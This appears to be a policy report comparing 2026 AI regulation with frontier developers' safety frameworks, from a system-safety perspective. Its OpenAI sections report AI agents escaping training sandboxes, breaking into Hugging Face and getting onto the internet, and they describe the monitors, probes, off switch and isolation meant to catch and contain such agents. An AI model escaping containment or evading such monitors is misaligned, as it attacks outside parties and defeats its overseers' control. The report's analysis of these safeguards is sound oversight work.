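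Newer rules have given authorities more power to act. The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. These powers may go unused, and using them would not show that anyone is safer. A company could pay a fine for late paperwork while its product remained dangerous, or avoid a fine because its paperwork was perfect.

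To show that a rule reduced harm, researchers would need to measure the harm before and after it applied. The delay to the AI Act gives them time to take the first measurement. Suppose 50 cities began recording in early 2027 how many of their benefit refusals an independent reviewer found to be wrong. After December 2027, some would install new tools that had to meet the Act's duties, while others would keep older tools that did not yet have to. If wrongful refusals fell from 40 to 20 per 1,000 in the first group and from 40 to 35 in the second, the duties might account for up to 15 of the first group's drop of 20. Newer tools might be better for other reasons, so the researchers would also need to compare systems of similar age and quality.

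Counts of complaints or reported incidents could not replace this review, because both may rise when people learn that someone will listen. The comparison also depends on cities knowing their error rates, and the city that used Avola did not know its own.

The table shows how far regulators had adopted each recommendation as of December 2026. The fourth recommendation has two rows, one for human oversight and one for safety culture and whistleblowing. "Guidance" means the item is voluntary, and "law" means a statute or regulation requires it, even if the requirement does not apply yet.

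| Recommendation | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | EU Code of Practice, most capable models | US federal guidance | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Dutch registers and rights assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-system scope | Law, limited to what providers can influence, with separate duties for deployers | Covers surrounding software and computing power, less on people | NIST guidance calls AI "socio-technical" | Mainly the developer and its models | List technology, staff roles and legal basis |
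| Hazard identification | Law, with no set method | Scenarios and risk modelling | NIST guidance; agencies must assess impacts | Law: published framework for catastrophic risk | Rights assessment, of uneven depth |
| Constraints and thresholds | Law: thresholds chosen by the provider; separate bans already apply | Risk levels and safety margins chosen by the company | Agencies must stop non-compliant uses unless they have a waiver | Law: developers disclose and follow their own policies | None set by the register |
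| Human oversight | Law, naming automation bias but setting no workload | Part of the company's safeguards | Agencies must provide oversight and a fail-safe | Through the developer's own governance | Describe the caseworker's role |
| Incident reporting | Law, for serious harm and rights violations | Serious incidents, with some data on near misses | NIST guidance | Law, with narrow definitions | Complaints, not necessarily compared |
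| Affected people | Law: complaints and explanations, but no duty to consult | Little direct role | NIST guidance on reporting and appeals; agencies must offer remedies | California lets the public report incidents | Public information of limited use to residents |
| Safety culture and whistleblowing | Law on whistleblowing | Healthy risk culture | NIST guidance on a "safety-first mindset" | Law: California protects some safety staff | Not a main purpose |
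| Status | Main duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Voluntary way to meet legal duties that the Commission can enforce | NIST's framework is voluntary; the memorandum binds agencies | California's law in force; New York's starts in January 2027 | In use |

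## What AI developers have adopted

Google has used STPA since at least 2021 to look for hazards in its online services. To limit severe risks from the most capable AI models, the companies that build them, including Google, rely instead on their own frontier safety frameworks. The influence of system safety is much clearer in Google's use of STPA than in these frameworks.

### Site reliability engineering

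Large technology companies use site reliability engineering (SRE) to keep their services running. Kroll and colleagues cite SRE as evidence that software companies can manage complex, constantly changing systems with methods like those of other safety-conscious industries.

Its main tool is the error budget. If a company wants a service to work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and those minutes are the budget. The product team can launch new features until outages use up the budget, and then it has to wait. Managers agree to this rule before anyone knows which launch it will delay.

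After an outage, engineers write a postmortem, a review meant to find causes in the system rather than someone to blame. They also rehearse disasters, sometimes by breaking part of a running service to see whether the service recovers.

According to the standard SRE textbook, error budgets remove politics from negotiations between reliability engineers and product developers. Kroll and colleagues think the politics only moves earlier, to when leaders decide whether to accept the error budget rule. Leaders often keep the right to override the rule, but SRE culture deliberately makes overrides difficult and requires a postmortem after each one.

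Kroll and colleagues think this precedent applies only partly to AI. SRE accepts "the right amount" of failure, whereas safety engineering tries to avoid defined losses altogether. The failures also harm different people. Downtime damages a company's own reputation, so its leaders have a long-term interest in binding themselves. But a family that loses its benefits because of a faulty model is usually not the developer's customer. In such cases, Kroll and colleagues suggest, regulation or other outside pressure may be needed to make leaders commit.

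### STPA inside Google

Google's engineers have encountered the first of these limits. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, must now never occur. The error budget for these losses is zero, and the company has turned to Leveson's methods to prevent them.

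Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and a program called the rightsizer cuts the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. Engineers had worked hard on the rightsizer's calculations but understood less about the usage figures it received. In 2021, those figures were far too low for one critical service. The rightsizer, working as designed, set the service's quota well below what it was using, and an outage followed.

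Google had allowed for such a mistake by delaying the cut for several weeks, so that somebody could step in. But nobody received notice of the pending cut, and it took effect and caused a significant outage.

In STPA's terms, the unsafe control action was to reduce a quota below what the service needed. The system was then in a hazardous state for weeks before any loss occurred, giving Google far more time to act than an alarm at the moment of failure would have. Falzone and Treynor Sloss add that, as they analyse more systems, they often find that engineers understand the feedback a controller receives less well than the commands it gives.

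They report that STPA has uncovered hundreds of ways in which Google's systems could fail, that each analysis took some engineer-weeks, and that the company dealt with the problems before they caused outages. This is encouraging, but the people reporting it champion the method, and they do not count the false alarms or the hazards that STPA missed. Google staff were still teaching the method in March 2026, when Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026, *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*) asked workshop participants to draw the control structure around engineers who respond to outages.

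All this work concerns online services. In 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found no systematic method of identifying hazards in frontier safety frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google has people who know STPA, so a lack of expertise cannot fully explain the gap in Google DeepMind's framework.

### If-then commitments

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

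The original policy consisted of if-then commitments, such as adding stricter safeguards against misuse and theft if a model became able to help people make biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly tracks three areas of capability, including one for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity, and its thresholds include High and Critical.

Developers have good reasons to start from what a model can do. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted a way to prepare for risks that did not exist yet but could appear quickly. In 2023 language models did little more than chat, and by 2026 they could browse the web, run code and operate a computer. A company that cannot list the future uses of its models can still name and test for the abilities that would worry it. Conditional commitments also mean it does not have to guard against dangers that its models cannot yet pose.

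Anthropic also hoped that the policy would force its staff to finish safeguards on time and that competitors would copy it. It claims some success with both. To meet its own standard, it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it put the standard into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version.

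### Deciding when a model has crossed a threshold

An if-then commitment works only if someone can tell when its condition has been met. Anthropic found this much harder than it expected. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

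When in doubt, the company added the safeguards anyway. That is a sensible rule for one developer, but Anthropic concedes that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for persuading governments and competitors to act. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports a similar difficulty with the threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

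Safety experts and OpenAI disagreed over the wording of the company's framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach High in cybersecurity, and the experts claimed that the framework then required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only when the ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model had not shown. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) notes that the models in the July attack on Hugging Face reportedly worked independently for days, which would seem to meet that condition.

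OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique of the 2025 version, had already pointed out how much discretion this left the company. It described the new version as clearly better than the old one, partly because the new version gave prominence to misaligned models used inside the company. But it concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally did not state how confident OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked.

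### Capabilities and losses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets thresholds for four dangers.

| Danger | When a model or system reaches the threshold | What the threshold depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Capability |
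| Novel chemical and biological weapons | It can replace the few experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Capability |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it heavily and give it wide access, and it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Capability and use |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of AI | Capability, or its effect on progress |

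The threshold for misaligned AI comes closest to a hazard in Leveson's sense, because it describes a state of the system as well as an ability of the model. Anthropic could end that state by removing some of the AI's access, without changing the model.

Each threshold in Anthropic's policy is meant to prevent a loss, but the range of losses is narrow. The policy covers catastrophes, which it describes as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A wrongful refusal of benefits is far outside this range, and a break-in at another company would usually be outside it too. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although Anthropic's own models breached outside organisations during tests in 2026. Anthropic considers other harms important but addresses them elsewhere, such as in its rules for users. A system safety analysis would begin by asking stakeholders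 which losses to include, but here the developer has already chosen them.

The policy has moved closer to system safety in how it treats models that cross a threshold. Earlier versions listed particular controls. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and wants developers to make "a strong argument" that the danger is contained, which is close to a safety case. But this is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to satisfy it for two of the four dangers and does not unconditionally promise to do so for any.

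### The end of the pause pledge

The previous version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was firmer. It described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In system safety terms, this was a constraint that Anthropic was responsible for enforcing. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

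Under its current policy, Anthropic must delay development in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must match their precautions before continuing development.

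These duties do not cover a close race among companies with weak safeguards, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in that case, but it has no obligation to. It also admits in the policy that it will often lack the information about competitors needed to apply either rule.

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective problem. It argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also doubts that one company could provide the safeguards that later models may need, citing a report by the research organisation RAND that describes the highest of RAND's security standards as "currently not possible".

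The argument is coherent, but acting on it weakens the constraint just when the pressure to ignore it is greatest. The US Navy similarly cut safety-critical work from the submarine Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner.

GovAI judges that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company would not keep. It leaves open whether the change will do more good than harm, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react. The old pledge was also less binding than it sounded. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written in a personal capacity, Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar promises.

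### Revision and drift

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026, for example, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body separate from the board, gained the power to request outside reviews.

Other revisions relaxed the policy. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In the same update it extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one had made teams put frequency ahead of quality. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that its next security standard had to withstand, and brought the standard into force the same month. It said that the dangers in question did not depend on a few employees stealing a model.

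Both explanations may be right, but people who disable a safeguard, such as a household that tapes over its garage door's sensor, also have reasons. An outsider can hardly tell from a single revision whether a company is learning or gradually weakening its safeguards. Anthropic publishes each version with a log of the changes, so outsiders can at least follow the sequence.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

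Much of what replaced the pledge is disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that estimates the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains why the company believes the benefits justify that risk. Each report must also identify important cases in which the company departed from the practices described in the last one, which is a direct check for drift.

The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve it too.

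Anthropic must get a full outside review of a report if it covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether the model has that ability, and its officers, board or trust decide whether the public version omits too much. When the company introduced these rules in February, none of its models required a review, although it was running trials. The trust can now also require a review of all or part of any report, in public or in private.

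The terms of a full review would be better in some respects than those METR and Redwood accepted at OpenAI. Reviewers would see almost the whole report and would not be allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. They could publish any criticism that did not reveal confidential information, including complaints about how the company had treated them. But they would be reviewing a document that Anthropic wrote, and the policy does not guarantee that they could see the company's logs or interview its staff.

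Anthropic also commissions outsiders about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic says this review covers compliance and "not substantive outcomes". The review could therefore confirm that Anthropic followed its procedures without providing evidence that they reduced risk, which is the evidence Kroll and colleagues think the field lacks.

### OpenAI's training pauses

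A capability threshold led to visible action at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave this finding and the Hugging Face attack as reasons to strengthen OpenAI's safeguards throughout training.

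Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and did not let many research projects resume until they met a tougher security standard. After an agent got onto the internet during training on 20 September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

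These pauses support the use of capability thresholds, which critics often dismiss as paperwork. But the August finding came almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had already caused a loss because they were capable, poorly isolated and poorly monitored, and capability thresholds measure only the first of these factors.

A pause affects the whole system because it stops the activity that creates the hazard while staff repair the safeguards. It is temporary, and the company decides when to end it, so any lasting improvement depends on what changes during the pause.

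### Monitoring and the power to stop

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July. OpenAI has since changed its practice as well as its written policy by making monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which now need roughly 20% more computing power.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's system first uses probes to look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then review that model's reasoning and tool use, and AI agents can examine the full record to decide whether a person should intervene.

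When OpenAI tested this system on records of the July attack, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In the September incident, it raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

The September result is better evidence because the system was handling a new event, not one OpenAI had already studied. Neither result shows how many false alarms staff must sort through, which affects how carefully they will read the next alert. The monitors are themselves AI models, so they may share blind spots with the models they monitor.

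Detection alone would not have been enough. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an alert drew staff's attention to agents' activity, and they advised that nobody needed to stop the test then running. OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room. Within 35 seconds of an order, it can stop a research project's models from producing further output. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so projects do not each have to provide their own off switch. In control-loop terms, monitoring improves observation and the Control Room improves the ability to act, but someone still has to know which behaviour justifies the order.

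### Isolation and safety cases

A simpler change by OpenAI best fits Leveson's advice. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company concludes that it should train frontier models without live internet access. It now runs them in restricted sandboxes inside separate virtual machines, on a network cut off from the internet. This is an attempt to eliminate a hazard instead of watching for it, and Kroll and colleagues describe elimination as the gold standard in Leveson's approach.

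The September escape resulted from a mistake in the settings of the domain name system, which computers use to look up internet addresses. Isolation therefore works only if it is maintained. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models search for ways out, which continually tests the assumption that the barriers still hold.

Kroll and colleagues recount a dispute among people who study accidents over whether extra controls reduce risk in a complex system or increase it by adding complexity. Following Leveson, they argue that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. A monitor added in a hurry after an incident may not meet these conditions, even if it works as designed.

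OpenAI has taken a step toward assessing the safety of the whole system rather than the model alone. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. At each stage, the company asks whether its protections, taken together, are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

OpenAI has also introduced safety cases and asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The safety argument therefore has to be made earlier, at a stage when a model can already do damage, as the July test showed. Mylius cites a 2025 prediction by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood that AI companies were unlikely to produce safety cases offering high assurance, because they would struggle to secure their models and to rule out scheming. OpenAI's adoption of safety cases does not refute this prediction, because Greenblatt's doubt was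 about how strong the arguments would be.

### What outsiders can verify

Most of the changes in 2026 reach beyond the model itself, but few of them are open to outside checks.

| Change | What it alters | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditional duty to delay | The company's rule for decisions | The wording, but not the judgements about competitors |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Disclosure and approval by leaders | The public version, and more if a review takes place |
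| OpenAI's training pauses | The whole activity, for a time | That a product has not appeared, but hardly whether a training run has stopped |
| OpenAI's monitoring and Control Room | Safeguards around the model, and the staff who respond | OpenAI's own account of the results |
| OpenAI's isolated training | The environment in which models learn | Very little, unless an escaped agent reaches somebody else's system |
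| OpenAI's safety cases and reviews | The company's rule for moving a model to the next stage | Only what OpenAI publishes |

Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were involved. A victim can therefore sometimes provide the outside check, but only after a loss has occurred.

### Staff, operators and affected people

Anthropic's policy includes fairly detailed protections for employees who report problems. They can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board gets a quarterly summary of the reports, whether or not they prove justified, and the company promises to prevent retaliation. At least 200 employees see the full version of each Risk Report, so many people could recognize and challenge a misleading public version. Like the whistleblowing laws, these measures help people who report their employer's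 failings more than people who want to admit their own mistakes.

Anthropic also plans to keep records of all critical work on AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The records would be valuable to investigators, but staff may become less open if they think the search could be used against them. Anthropic would therefore need to separate learning from discipline, as aviation does.

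Senior managers still have authority over releases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes an internal advisory group that assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board now oversees such decisions. In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, by contrast, managers may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a safety test is if leaders routinely release products that fail it. Having an advisory group does not resolve this problem unless the group's advice can stop a release.

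AI developers give less attention to operators, the people who answer alerts. OpenAI's figures on response times suggest that it has thought about their work, but Anthropic's policy does not cover how many alerts one person should handle or how much time a reviewer needs. These details matter because someone who can answer an alert in three minutes during a quiet week may not be able to when several training runs raise alerts at once.

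Anthropic's policy gives no role to the people AI may harm. It requires outside reviewers to be experts in testing models for dangerous abilities, and it has the company's executives decide whether the benefits to the world justify the risks.

The table summarises what Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted by late November 2026. The fifth recommendation has two rows because the companies have done more to check their own systems than to let others check them.

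| Recommendation | Uptake | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Treat safety as a property of the whole system | Partly adopted | OpenAI assesses a model's protections and access together, and one of Anthropic's thresholds depends on use |
| Start from hazards | Largely absent | Thresholds start mainly from capabilities, while Google's published use of STPA concerns online services |
| State constraints that somebody must enforce | Partly adopted | OpenAI trains without live internet access, but Anthropic's duty to delay now depends on its competitors |
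| Design work and organisations to prevent error | Partly adopted | Anthropic protects staff who report breaches, and OpenAI can stop models quickly, but leaders keep the final say over releases |
| Keep checking systems: inside the company | Adopted | OpenAI monitors its frontier training runs, and Anthropic reports on departures from its stated practice |
| Keep checking systems: from outside | Partly adopted | Outside reviews depend largely on the companies' own decisions |
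| Give affected people a role | Absent | Anthropic's policy involves employees and experts only, and OpenAI's reviews rest with an internal group and a board committee |
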